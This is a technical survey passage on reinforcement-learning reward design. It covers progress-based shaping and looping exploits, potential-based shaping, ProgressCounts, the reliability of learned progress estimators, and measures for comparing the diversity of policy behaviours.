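Suppose a robot's progress is 0.2 when its hand is above a cup and 0.5 when it holds the cup. The robot picks the cup up, puts it down and picks it up again, so its progress goes 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5.

| What the reward pays for | First pick-up | Putting down | Second pick-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level of progress | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Advances only | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
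| The signed change | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After repeated pick-ups, the robot ends up where a single pick-up would have left it. Only a reward based on the signed change in progress gives the same total of 0.3 in both cases. A reward for advances alone adds another 0.3 with every repetition.

Without a time limit, looping can be worth more than finishing. Suppose one more action after the pick-up would complete the task, earning the remaining advance of 0.5 and a task reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, picking the cup up and finishing is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.73. Picking it up and putting it down forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.95²) = 3.08. If the reward equals the level of progress, the robot can collect 0.5 at every step just by holding the cup still, which is worth 10.

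In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested the advance-only bonus in two small grid worlds. The agent had to cross either a wall or a line of lava through a single gap, and could see only the squares around it. Progress was the straight-line distance covered towards the goal. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every rollout. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 2, while the task reward is at most 1.

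A designer could instead give reward only when progress exceeds its highest value so far in the rollout, as the *Minecraft* study did for item counts. That stops the loop, but the robot then gets no penalty for dropping the cup.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

The signed change in the table ignores discounting. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the exact form. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds

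r_bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the best. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a rollout of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted bonuses are added up, every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. For the cup at γ = 0.95, the three bonuses are 0.275, −0.31 and 0.275, and their discounted sum is 0.95³ × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.23. If the term for the last state is zero, every rollout from the same start receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps in a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

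Even a badly wrong progress estimate Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, which makes this form attractive for learned estimates. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### When the guarantee lapses

The sum depends on the last state, so the designer has to set Φ to zero wherever a rollout ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuitive explanation that each step takes back the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added.

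In the maze, let Φ be the number of squares walked along the short corridor, divided by ten. The first nine moves earn bonuses that shrink from 0.095 to 0.055, and the move into the exit earns −0.9. This last amount only takes back what the agent received in advance, so it doesn't penalise success. Falling into a pit from the ninth square also earns −0.9. If the pits kept their progress values instead, an agent that fell on its tenth move would end a failed rollout with a bonus worth 0.54.

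Time limits cause a similar problem because they end a rollout in an ordinary state. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that the return then includes γᵀ·Φ(s_T). The agent therefore benefits from being far along when time runs out, even on a route that leads nowhere. With γ = 0.99, stopping at progress 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.41 to the return after 20 steps, but only 0.02 after 324. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off removes the effect.

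Estimates that depend on earlier events, or that change during training, can keep the guarantee. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Devlin and Kudenko had extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. But it also reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that a method for converting arbitrary rewards into potentials could change the best policy after all.

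The theorem doesn't cover milestone bonuses, even if the agent can collect each one only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this point about rewards written by language models. For example, a single bonus of 0.2 at the midpoint of the maze's long corridor raises that route's return from 0.51 to 0.66. The short corridor's return is still 0.63, so the agent now gets a higher return from the slower route.

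### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, and an agent early in training is far from it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials based on straight-line distance and on the shortest walkable path, and ran each condition ten times. The first two columns of results are for the lava task with a view of 7 by 7 squares, and the last is for the wall task with a view of 5 by 5.

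| Bonus | Final success, lava | Early rollouts that ended in lava | Runs that never learned, wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Potential, straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% | 0 of 10 |
| Potential, shortest path | 93% | 28.9% | 3 of 10 |
| Advances only, straight-line distance | 0% | 7.7% | Not tested |

On the lava task, agents without a bonus mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap. The potential based on the shortest path gave them this information, since that path leads through the gap. The straight line to the goal often leads into the lava. The potential based on it had a lower success rate, which could be chance, but the extra deaths clearly come from the bonus for stepping into the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar defined Φ as minus the remaining distance, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway there, stepping into the lava moves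 Φ from −0.5 to 0 and earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Reaching the goal brings the same total bonus plus the task reward, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent has to find the goal before it can learn this.

The three failures on the wall task remain unexplained. With a negative potential, the agent receives a small reward for every step, even for turning on the spot, and in the failed runs a rollout that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Adding 1 to the potential reverses this effect, but the agent still never learned the task in 2 of 10 runs. Designers who use a potential should therefore compare it with training on the task reward alone.

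### ProgressCounts: counting visits to stages of the task

Progress can also define the bins for a count bonus. ProgressCounts works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo receives code that lists the simulator's variables, a short description of the task, and three helper functions for measuring distances and differences in rotation.
2. It writes a function that returns one number for each stage of the task and states whether that number should rise or fall.
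3. The method rescales each number, using the range in the first data from the simulator.
4. It divides each number into bins and adds the bin numbers together. In a task with two stages, the first has 20 bins and the second has 1,000, to encourage exploration close to the goal.
5. The agent earns the task reward plus a bonus proportional to 1/√c, where c is the number of visits to the current bin.

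One task is to grip a cup by its two handles and turn it. The language model's function returned the average distance from the hands to the handles and the remaining rotation. If the hands are halfway to the handles and the cup is a quarter turned, the bin is 10 + 250 = 260.

Counting visits requires less of the progress function than using its value as the reward. If the function measured distance in centimetres instead of metres, a direct reward would be a hundred times as large, but the bins would be the same after rescaling. An agent that loops between two bins gets a smaller reward on every pass. The function also leaves out most of what the agent observes, so a noisy television can't attract the agent unless the language model includes the screen in the function.

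Sarukkai and colleagues compared the method with two variants. One used the summed progress values directly as the reward. The other counted visits to bins from SimHash, a general-purpose method that groups similar observations without knowledge of the task. The figures are success rates.

| Task | ProgressCounts | Progress as direct reward | Generic hashed bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
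| Pouring position for a kettle | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removing a bottle cap | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Opening a door outward | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Underarm catch | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Putting an object in a bucket | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

The first column averages five runs per task, but the other two come from single runs. The kettle, the bottle cap and the door account for nearly 90% of the gap between counting and direct reward, so a few unlucky runs could explain much of it. The case against generic bins is stronger, because they failed completely on every catching task and did better than ProgressCounts on only one task, by 0.01.

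ProgressCounts also did slightly better than Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes and revises whole reward functions. Eureka averaged a success rate of 0.56 and tried 80 reward functions per task, while ProgressCounts tried four progress functions. But ProgressCounts was much worse at lifting a pot (0.22 against 0.70), and it scored 0.07 or less on six of the 20 tasks. On one of these, catching two objects at once, it reached 0.55 when Sarukkai and colleagues gave it twenty times as much simulated experience.

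In a separate test in grid worlds, progress bins replaced RND as the measure of novelty inside NovelD. The agent then needed less experience in all eight mazes, including 29 million steps instead of 72 million in the hardest. Progress bins had an advantage in this comparison because the helper functions could search the whole map for the shortest path.

### How a progress function fails

Without the helper functions, the language model added an irrelevant feature to the function for the underarm catch, and success fell from 0.76 to zero. The original function used only the object's distance from the goal. The new one also returned the object's speed, as if slowing down were a second stage of the task. Under the binning rule, speed got 1,000 bins and distance only 20, so the agent could earn most of its bonus by making the object move at many different speeds.

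Success on the cup task fell from 0.97 to zero when the language model wrote the bins itself and had to guess the relevant ranges. Its code checked whether each hand was within 5 centimetres of its handle and whether the cup was within 0.1 radians of its target. It then multiplied the three yes-or-no results together, which left only two bins, one for meeting every condition and one for everything else. The task accepts a cup within 0.785 radians, so the agent could have succeeded without ever leaving the "everything else" bin.

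A designer can find both errors before training with a few lines of code that run a random policy and plot how many bins it fills and which variable changes when the bin changes.

### When one scale hides other routes

Adding the scores for each part of a task loses information even when each score is correct. Suppose a task has two parts, each scored from 0 to 4. An agent that has done three quarters of the first part and one quarter of the second is at (3,1), and the sum is 4. An agent that has done one quarter of the first part and three quarters of the second is at (1,3), but its sum is also 4.

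If the agent has visited (3,1) a hundred times, its first visit to (1,3) counts as visit 101 to bin 4 and earns a bonus of 0.10. If the method keeps the pair as it is, (1,3) is a new bin and earns 1. The agent therefore has much more reason to try the second part first.

ProgressCounts has this weakness. In the cup task, finishing the first stage moves the agent up by 20 bins, and so does turning the cup by 2 per cent of its range. An agent that has already turned the cup that far earns little more for learning to grip the handles. ProgressCounts still reached 0.97 on this task, so the overlap did no visible harm there. The grid-world version avoids the overlap by counting the second stage only once the first is complete, but this fixes the order of the stages.

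A single measure of remaining distance has the same effect in the maze. An agent that has mastered the short corridor has visited every distance from ten moves down to one. The long corridor starts thirteen moves from the exit, so only its first three squares fall into new bins. If the designer rewards changes in distance instead, entering the long corridor counts as a setback.

Keeping a separate score for each part of the task takes more experience than adding the scores together. Two parts scored from 0 to 4 give 9 possible sums but 25 pairs. Five parts scored from 0 to 10 give 51 sums but 161,051 combinations, most of which would have almost no data. A designer can use coarser scores, or score separately only the parts that an agent could do in a different order. The same list of scores can also be used as a behaviour descriptor for comparing policies.

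### How reliable learned estimates are

Most learned estimates treat elapsed time as progress. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that robots also wait, search and undo their own work. In an example from *Grana* (2026), a robot has completed six of nine subtasks when it loses the screw it is meant to insert. It spends 19 seconds carrying a drill to the empty hole and back, then picks up the screw again and inserts it 37 seconds after the subtask began. *Grana* keeps the progress label at 6/9 during the detour and raises it to 7/9 when the screw is in. Time-based labels would have counted the detour as half of the subtask's progress.

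Progress is also hard to measure when different stages of a task look alike. In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 120 recordings of 24 robot tasks in which the current image isn't enough to judge progress. On a scale from 0 to 100, five progress models were off by 15.6 to 31.0 points on average. When a robot pressed the same button eight times, the estimate stayed nearly the same throughout. In another recording, the estimate was 78 per cent after the robot had inserted one of three tubes.

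The errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points when the researchers supplied the current step and its true position on the overall scale. They conclude that the models can judge progress but lose track of the step. The evidence that the models lose track of the step is stronger than the evidence that they can judge progress. The recordings average 4.6 steps, so one step covers about 22 points. If progress rises steadily within a step, a model that always answered the step's midpoint would be off by only about 5 points on average. When the models had to start each step from their own previous estimate, their errors ranged from 4.7 to 17.1 points.

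A more practical version has general vision-language models work out the current step and check when the robot has finished it. This cut one progress model's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points. On videos that stopped before the task was complete, the error fell from 32.7 to 7.3. But processing one recording took almost two minutes, which is too slow to reward a robot as it moves.

Reversals are even harder to measure. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings in which a robot lost something it had achieved and never got it back, so the estimate of its progress should have been lower afterwards. A model trained on time labels gave a lower estimate in 41.6 per cent of cases. Adding examples of real stalls, losses and recoveries raised the figure to 54.5 per cent. Training on those examples without the time labels raised it to 58.9 per cent, but the estimates varied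 by only about 0.002 within a recording, which is too little to guide an agent.

Even this imperfect estimate helped when Nie and colleagues used it as a potential. Across 40 simulated tasks, robots succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent with the task reward alone. Two other learned progress models reached about 48 per cent, and on two of the four groups of tasks both scored lower than the task reward alone, though in one case by less than 0.1 points. On three real insertion tasks, success after half an hour of training was 60.0 per cent with Event2Reward and 23.3 per cent without a progress reward. A potential can speed up learning even if it misses many reversals, so a better policy doesn't prove that the estimate is faithful, as Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey.

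Models made for a single task are much more accurate. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 rollouts of a robot handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles, and marked the mistakes in 263 of them. Their model, REMORA, uses a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each level of progress. If an image could show either 30 or 70 per cent progress, the average of 50 would be wrong either way, so REMORA selects the likely level closest to its previous estimate.

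| Average error, in points out of 100 | Parcels | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| REMORA, using the median instead | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| SARM, an earlier model | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The parcel result is almost no use for studying mistakes, because only one of the 196 test rollouts contained any. In the bottle test, 25 of the 120 rollouts contained mistakes, and the choice of level mattered a lot. But REMORA's lead over SARM was small, and SARM was better at ordering the moments of a rollout by progress. Mistakes also take up only about 3 per cent of the labelled bottle frames, so a model can have a low average error and still estimate progress poorly during a mistake. Every rollout in the collection ends in success, so the benchmark can't test how a model scores a failure that the robot never repairs.

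We have the least evidence on how progress models handle unfamiliar ways of completing a task. *Grana* relies on a fixed order of subtasks, and Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same two tasks with one robot. Some of their parcels needed no turning or centring, but their annotators had defined which steps could be skipped. According to the survey, unusual subtask orders are among the hardest conditions for a progress model, and tests on smooth, successful demonstrations can't separate real progress from elapsed time. A designer who wants the agent to find its own solutions should record a few rollouts that complete the task in a different order and check that the progress estimate rises on those too.

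## Deciding when two behaviours are different

A designer who wants several solutions to one task needs a way to measure how different two policies are. Many methods reduce each policy to a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what the policy does, and measure the distance between the lists. Others compare the policies' actions or visited states directly. The choice matters because a diversity bonus rewards any difference the measure detects, even one that a person watching the agents would not notice.

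### Comparing actions

The comparison that takes the least computation uses the actions that two policies would choose in the same states:

D_action = average over states s of d(π₁(·|s), π₂(·|s))

Here π(·|s) is the set of probabilities that policy π gives to the actions in state s, and d measures the difference between two such sets. In the simplest case, d is 1 where the policies choose different actions and 0 where they choose the same one. Since D_action depends only on the policies' outputs, training can adjust it directly.

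D_action can be far too small. In the maze with two corridors, a policy that takes the short corridor and one that takes the long corridor can choose the same move on every square except the start, because each corridor square has only one move onward. The start and the two corridors have 23 squares in all, so D_action is 1/23, or about 0.04, even though the routes share only the start and the exit. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) calls this the doorway problem.

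D_action can also be far too large. If the agent has a button that does nothing, two policies that walk down the same corridor can differ at every step in how often they press it. Kanervisto and colleagues show two more cases in small grid worlds. When the environment replaces most moves with random ones, two policies with opposite preferences wander in the same way, but D_action doesn't change. D_action also includes differences between the policies in squares that neither can reach.

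### Comparing where agents go

Running the policies and recording their states avoids these problems. One option is to compare only the final states:

D_final = ‖s_T − s′_T‖

Comparing behaviours by where they end suits a robot that should learn to reach many places. It cannot help find different routes through the maze, because every successful rollout ends at the exit.

Another option is to compare how the policies divide their time. If ρ(s) is the share of steps that a policy spends in state s, then

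D_visit = ½·Σ_s |ρ₁(s) − ρ₂(s)|

is 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when the policies have no state in common. For the two corridors it is 0.87. But D_visit can't go above 1, so it treats all policies without shared states as equally different. Two paths that run side by side through neighbouring squares are as far apart as two paths on opposite sides of the grid.

The earth mover's distance corrects this by including how far apart the states are:

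D_state = lowest possible average of ‖s − s′‖ over all ways of pairing π₁'s states with π₂'s

It is the average distance one would have to move the first policy's visited states to turn them into the second policy's.

*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares the measures on a five-by-five grid, where the agent must get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Two of the policies zigzag along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. To a person, the two zigzags look more like each other than either does to the edge path, but their actions differ in half of the visited squares, while those of a zigzag and the edge path differ in only an eighth. The second figure is low because a policy's actions in squares it never enters are arbitrary, and here they happen to match. The earth mover's distance, summed over the seven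 squares between start and goal, agrees with the person's judgement, giving 5.7 for the two zigzags and 11.3 for a zigzag and the edge path.

The same researchers then trained teams in a simulated football game. An idle player far from the ball can choose any action without affecting the play, so a team can raise D_action by making that player act at random. The researchers trained four policies per method and counted the different passing routes the four used, averaging the count over three runs.

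| What the method counted as different | Three attackers | Counter-attack, 11 players | Corner kick, 11 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| State distance, learned | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Action probabilities, otherwise the same method | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| State distance, fixed formula | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixed formula with actions added to the state | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Nothing (training repeated with new random seeds) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

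With three runs and standard deviations of up to 0.8, no single gap is certain. But using actions did the most harm in the eleven-player scenarios, where more players can be idle, and this supports the explanation. Action-based measures do better when every action has an effect. On a simulated humanoid, an action-based method matched the fixed formula but did not match the learned version.

A measure based on states can fail too. Fu and colleagues first scored the football teams by state entropy, which measures how widely the visited states are spread. In the counter-attack, a set of four policies that used four different passing routes scored 0.0378, lower than the 0.0397 scored by a set that always passed to the same player. Shooting from a new position changes the players' coordinates a lot, while an extra pass between neighbours hardly changes them. The researchers therefore recorded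 which player was nearest the ball at each step, dropped the steps when the ball was between players, and removed repeats. This left the passing route, an ordered list of players.

### Order and timing

The passing route is a history-based feature, computed from the course of a rollout instead of from single states. Such features are sometimes necessary. Suppose two agents start in the middle of a corridor of three cells. One goes left, back to the middle and then right, while the other goes right, back to the middle and then left. They end in different cells, but each has been in the middle twice and in each of the other cells once, so D_visit is zero.

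If both agents take one more step, back to the middle, they end in the same cell with the same visit counts. They have also taken each action in each cell the same number of times, because they made the same four moves in a different order, so only a feature that depends on order can separate them.

One such measure compares whole rollouts step by step. In *Behaviorally Diverse Traffic Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, Shiroshita, Maruyama and colleagues (2020) use the average distance between two vehicles' positions at the same moment:

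D_path = (1/T)·Σ_t ‖s_t − s′_t‖

where T is the length of the shorter rollout. With the cells numbered −1, 0 and 1, the agents' positions are 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and D_path is 0.8.

However, D_path also counts differences in timing. If the first agent waits one step before setting off, its first five positions are 0, 0, −1, 0, 1. Its distance from its own earlier rollout is 0.8, so a short pause counts as much as reversing the order. Dynamic time warping corrects for this by stretching the rollouts in time until they line up as closely as possible. The remaining total distance is 0 for the pause and 2 for the reversed order. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this method to compare driving scenarios.

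| Measure | Agents stop at opposite ends | Both return to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average action in the middle cell | 0 | 0 |
| Final cell | 2 | 0 |
| Undiscounted visits | 0 | 0 |
| Step-by-step distance | 1 | 0.8 |
| Order of the side visits | Different | Different |

A designer who cares only about certain events can record their order and ignore everything else. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) defines a behaviour in a maze as the sequence of checkpoints the agent passes. This ignores pauses and small detours, but someone has to choose the checkpoints. The method also becomes unwieldy with many events, since ten events can happen in 3.6 million orders.

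Progress scores offer a middle way. Suppose a task has two parts that the agent can do in either order, and each part has a progress score from 0 to 1. The final progress is (1,1) both times. The history of the scores is (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) if the agent does part one first, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) if it starts with part two. One number separates them:

order = Σ_t p₁(t)·[p₂(t+1) − p₂(t)]

This measure adds up the agent's progress on part two, weighting each increment by how much of part one was complete at the time. The result is 1 if the agent finishes part one before starting part two, and 0 if it does the reverse. An agent that does half of part one, half of part two and then the remaining halves in the same order gets 0.75. Pauses don't affect the result because the agent makes no progress during them.

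This number is one term of the path signature, a standard list of features for ordered data. *Path Signatures for Diversity in Probabilistic Trajectory Optimisation* (2023) describes the first levels of the signature geometrically. The first level gives the path's overall displacement, and the second includes an area that changes sign when the order of the path's points is reversed. Signatures ignore speed, and they summarise the whole rollout, so a designer doesn't have to decide which moment matters. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) proposes them as behaviour descriptors for this reason.

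The list of terms grows quickly with the number of measured quantities, d. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) counts 1 + d + d² terms in the first two levels, which is 7 for two progress scores and 601 for 24 robot sensors. Signatures can also miss a path that only retraces its own steps. The agent's position in the three-cell corridor does this, so the signature of position alone is the same for both agents. Adding time as a second coordinate removes the ambiguity, but then pauses affect the signature again.

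### When a policy needs memory

A measure that detects order is useful only if the policy can reliably produce different orders. In the corridor, an agent that goes left first and right second must take different actions in the same cell. If its only input is the current cell, it can't distinguish the first visit from the second, so the best it can do is choose at random. With even odds, it goes left then right in a quarter of rollouts, right then left in another quarter, and to the same side twice in the remaining half.

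The two-part task doesn't have this problem if the agent can observe its progress scores. A policy without memory can start with part one at (0,0) and move on to part two at (1,0). A policy needs memory when a later choice should depend on an earlier one that the current observation doesn't reveal.

Petitbois and colleagues built a data set that shows this. Half of its demonstrations pass checkpoints 6, 4 and 1 on the way to the goal, and the other half pass 7, 4 and 2. Both routes go through checkpoint 4. If a policy without memory copied the demonstrated actions there, about half of its rollouts would combine the start of one route with the end of the other, which no demonstrator did. The researchers give the policy an extra input that identifies the intended behaviour and stays fixed for the whole rollout. They prefer this to a full record of the past, which can slow the policy down and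 doesn't let a user choose the behaviour.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives agents new behaviours whenever an important event occurs. In its Pressure Plate task, agents can't tell from a single observation which phase of the task they are in. When each agent had one fixed behaviour, the last agent got stuck behind a door. The event-based method was the only one tested that finished the task. According to the paper, a policy with memory could represent the same solution, but the event-based method is easier and more stable to train.

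### AutoQD: comparing visited states and actions automatically

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, compute descriptors without asking anyone to choose events or features. They start from the occupancy measure, which is a discounted version of the visit shares and includes actions:

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)·Σ_t γᵗ·P(s_t = s and a_t = a)

The method turns each state and action into a list of features φ(s, a), which are cosine waves with random directions and frequencies. It then averages these features over n rollouts:

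ψ_π = (1/n)·Σ_rollouts (1 − γ)·Σ_t γᵗ·φ(s_t, a_t)

The distance ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖ approximates the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Nearby states get similar features, so two policies that visit neighbouring states count as closer than two policies that visit opposite ends of the room. AutoQD then compresses the 100 features into four numbers, choosing the directions in which good policies vary most.

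A theorem states that the distance between embeddings approaches the true discrepancy as the numbers of samples and features grow, and that the probability of exceeding a given error falls exponentially. The last step of the proof, which converts squared distances to distances, uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Convergence still follows, because two non-negative numbers never differ by more than the square root of the difference between their squares, but the proof doesn't establish the stated rate. The bound also guarantees nothing at the experiments' settings, because for an error of 0.75 and five rollouts per policy, one of its terms is already 3.2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

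The method barely distinguishes behaviours that differ only in order. Its discount factor is 0.999, so in the corridor example the discounted visits to the left cell differ by only 0.002 between the two agents. Some different behaviours even have exactly the same occupancy measure. For example, one agent might alternate between left and right forever, starting with left, while another has no memory and goes left from the middle with probability 1/(1 + γ²), which is 0.5005. Their occupancy measures are identical, although the first agent follows a strict pattern and the second chooses at random with almost equal odds. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis rely on each policy having its own occupancy measure, which is true only for policies without memory in environments that the agent can fully observe.

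The AutoQD experiments used six simulated robots, with three runs each. A quality-diversity algorithm divided the space of descriptors into cells and kept the best policy it found for each cell. The first score in the table is the sum of the best policies' returns, in units of 10,000, after sorting the policies by hand-designed descriptors. The second, the Vendi score, estimates how many different policies a collection contains. For ten policies, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they have nothing in common.

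| Robot | AutoQD, total return | Best other method | AutoQD, effective number of policies | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.4 | 182.6 | 72.4 | 39.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 3.4 | 12.2 | 5.5 |

AutoQD beat even the method that searched with the hand-designed descriptors on total return. Total return and the Vendi score may both favour AutoQD somewhat. A total over cells tends to be higher for larger collections, and the Vendi score measured similarity with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses, though with a separate set of random features.

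On HalfCheetah, AutoQD found many slow policies that slid along the ground with small leg movements, and its automatic descriptor counted them as diverse. On Walker2d, AutoQD concentrated on variations in foot movement and missed gaits that lift the whole leg. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suspect that the search settled early on stable movements and that the descriptor's four numbers could then describe little else.

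### Descriptors learned from whole rollouts

A neural network can learn a descriptor that takes order into account if its input is the entire rollout. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with a method called AURORA. They recorded 18 joint and body measurements 30 times in each three-second rollout. An encoder E compressed these 540 numbers into a short descriptor,

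b = E(s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

and a decoder tried to reconstruct the rollout from it. The reconstruction error trained both networks.

Since the descriptor b is computed from the rollout, its entropy can't exceed that of the rollouts. A wide spread of descriptors therefore guarantees at least as much variety in the rollouts, though that variety may not be useful.

On each of three tasks, a descriptor hand-written for that task gave the widest coverage, but these descriptors did worse outside their own task. Searches based on the robot's final position or on how long each leg touched the ground never found a way for the robot to roll onto its back, while AURORA did. A descriptor that averaged each measurement over time did not cover more than AURORA on any task.

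The AutoQD experiments included two versions of AURORA, one that encoded only the last state and one that encoded whole rollouts. The whole-rollout version had a higher total return on all six robots, though the two were nearly equal on HalfCheetah. AutoQD did better than both. Order may matter little in walking, where the same movements repeat throughout the rollout.

Learning from long sequences is also hard. Of the measures that Kanervisto and colleagues compared, only an encoder of whole trajectories preserved the order of states. It was slow to train and performed poorly, probably because future states were difficult to predict.

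Reconstruction has another drawback in a noisy environment. If a television shows random pictures, the encoder can lower its error by storing information about them. Grillotti and Cully's robot and simulator were deterministic, so their experiment couldn't reveal this problem.

### Noise that looks like diversity

Suppose the average squared distance between descriptors is 0.1 for two rollouts of the same policy and 0.5 for rollouts of two different policies. The ratio is 5, so the policies are easy to tell apart. Adding features that contain noise with a total variance of 0.4 raises the expected squared distance between any two independent rollouts by 0.8, whichever policies produced them. The distances become 0.9 and 1.3, and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

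Two rollouts of one policy are now further apart than two different policies were before. If the bonus rewarded any distance above 0.5, the agent would receive it for running the same policy twice.

One remedy is to average the features over several rollouts of each policy before measuring the distance. In this example, the real difference between the policies contributes 0.4 of the 1.3 distance, and random variation contributes the other 0.9. Averaging over ten rollouts divides the random part by ten, so two batches from the same policy are 0.09 apart and two from different policies are 0.49 apart, which brings the ratio back to 5.4. Averaging the distances instead of the features would still give 0.9 and 1.3.

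Averaging over rollouts can make different policies look the same. If a policy ends at the left of the corridor half the time and at the right the other half, its average final position is the middle, the same as for a policy that never moves. Recording the share of rollouts that end in each cell avoids this. The number of rollouts needed also depends on the measure. When Kanervisto and colleagues resampled the same policies, distances based on a single Gaussian fitted to the visited states needed many rollouts to become stable. Distances based on a mixture of 64 Gaussians, first fitted to all policies together, were more stable with fewer rollouts.

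The designer can also drop features that the agent can't influence, which restores the ratio to 5 in the example. Training features to predict the agent's actions removes some of these automatically, but not noise that the agent can trigger. A learned distance can also ignore some noise. In the football game with three attackers, Fu and colleagues doubled the size of the state by adding random numbers, and their learned distance still led to three different strategies. They didn't report this test for the larger scenarios.

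Shiroshita and colleagues remove chance from simulated traffic scenarios by fixing each scenario's random seed. A policy then always produces the same path in the same scenario, so any difference between two policies' paths there comes from the policies. They compare two policies only in scenarios where both reach the goal without a collision.

Whatever the features, the designer should compare the distance between policies with the distance within each policy:

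1. Collect several rollouts of each policy and compute a descriptor for each rollout.
2. Average the squared distances between rollouts of the same policy.
3. Average the squared distances between rollouts of different policies.
4. Subtract the within-policy average from the between-policy average.

In the example, the result is 0.4 with or without the noisy features. The noise still makes the estimate less precise, so the designer needs more rollouts to be sure the result is above zero.

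A second comparison, with repeated ordinary training, shows whether the diversity bonus has had any effect. Training the same method twice with different random seeds usually gives somewhat different policies. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this variability by comparing the policies' action distributions in the states they actually reach. If policies trained with a bonus are no further apart than policies from repeated ordinary training, the bonus has added no diversity. To set their threshold, Fu and colleagues train two policies without any diversity requirement, measure the distance between them, and require 1.2 or 1.4 times that distance. Repeated training can be a strong baseline, and on its own it did almost as well as their method in the football game with three attackers.

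Search makes the noise problem worse because it favours lucky rollouts. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) explains that a noisy policy can land in a new archive cell once and never behave that way again. Since the archive keeps the best result for each cell, it fills up with such policies. The paper fixes this by changing each stored policy until it reliably belongs in its cell. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) scores reproducibility as 1 minus the normalised variance of the descriptor over repeated evaluations, which a designer can calculate for any archive.

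Features that record order need the same checks. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) compares the orders in which two robot policies moved objects from identical starts. One policy sometimes varied its first choice less than the other, but in all three scenes where the paper compares the full order, the interval for the difference in variety included zero. In a lunch-packing scene, the order recorded for one successful attempt also depended on how far an object had to travel before it counted as moved.

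### Whose differences count

A more basic objection is that no measure of behaviour is neutral, because each one depends on somebody's view of what matters. Even the choice of units can change which of two policies counts as more different from a third. Suppose policy A covers 10 metres in 10 seconds, B covers 11 metres in the same time, and C covers 10 metres in 10.5 seconds. Measured in metres and seconds, B is further from A than C is. If the designer records time in tenths of a second instead, C is five times as far from A as B is.

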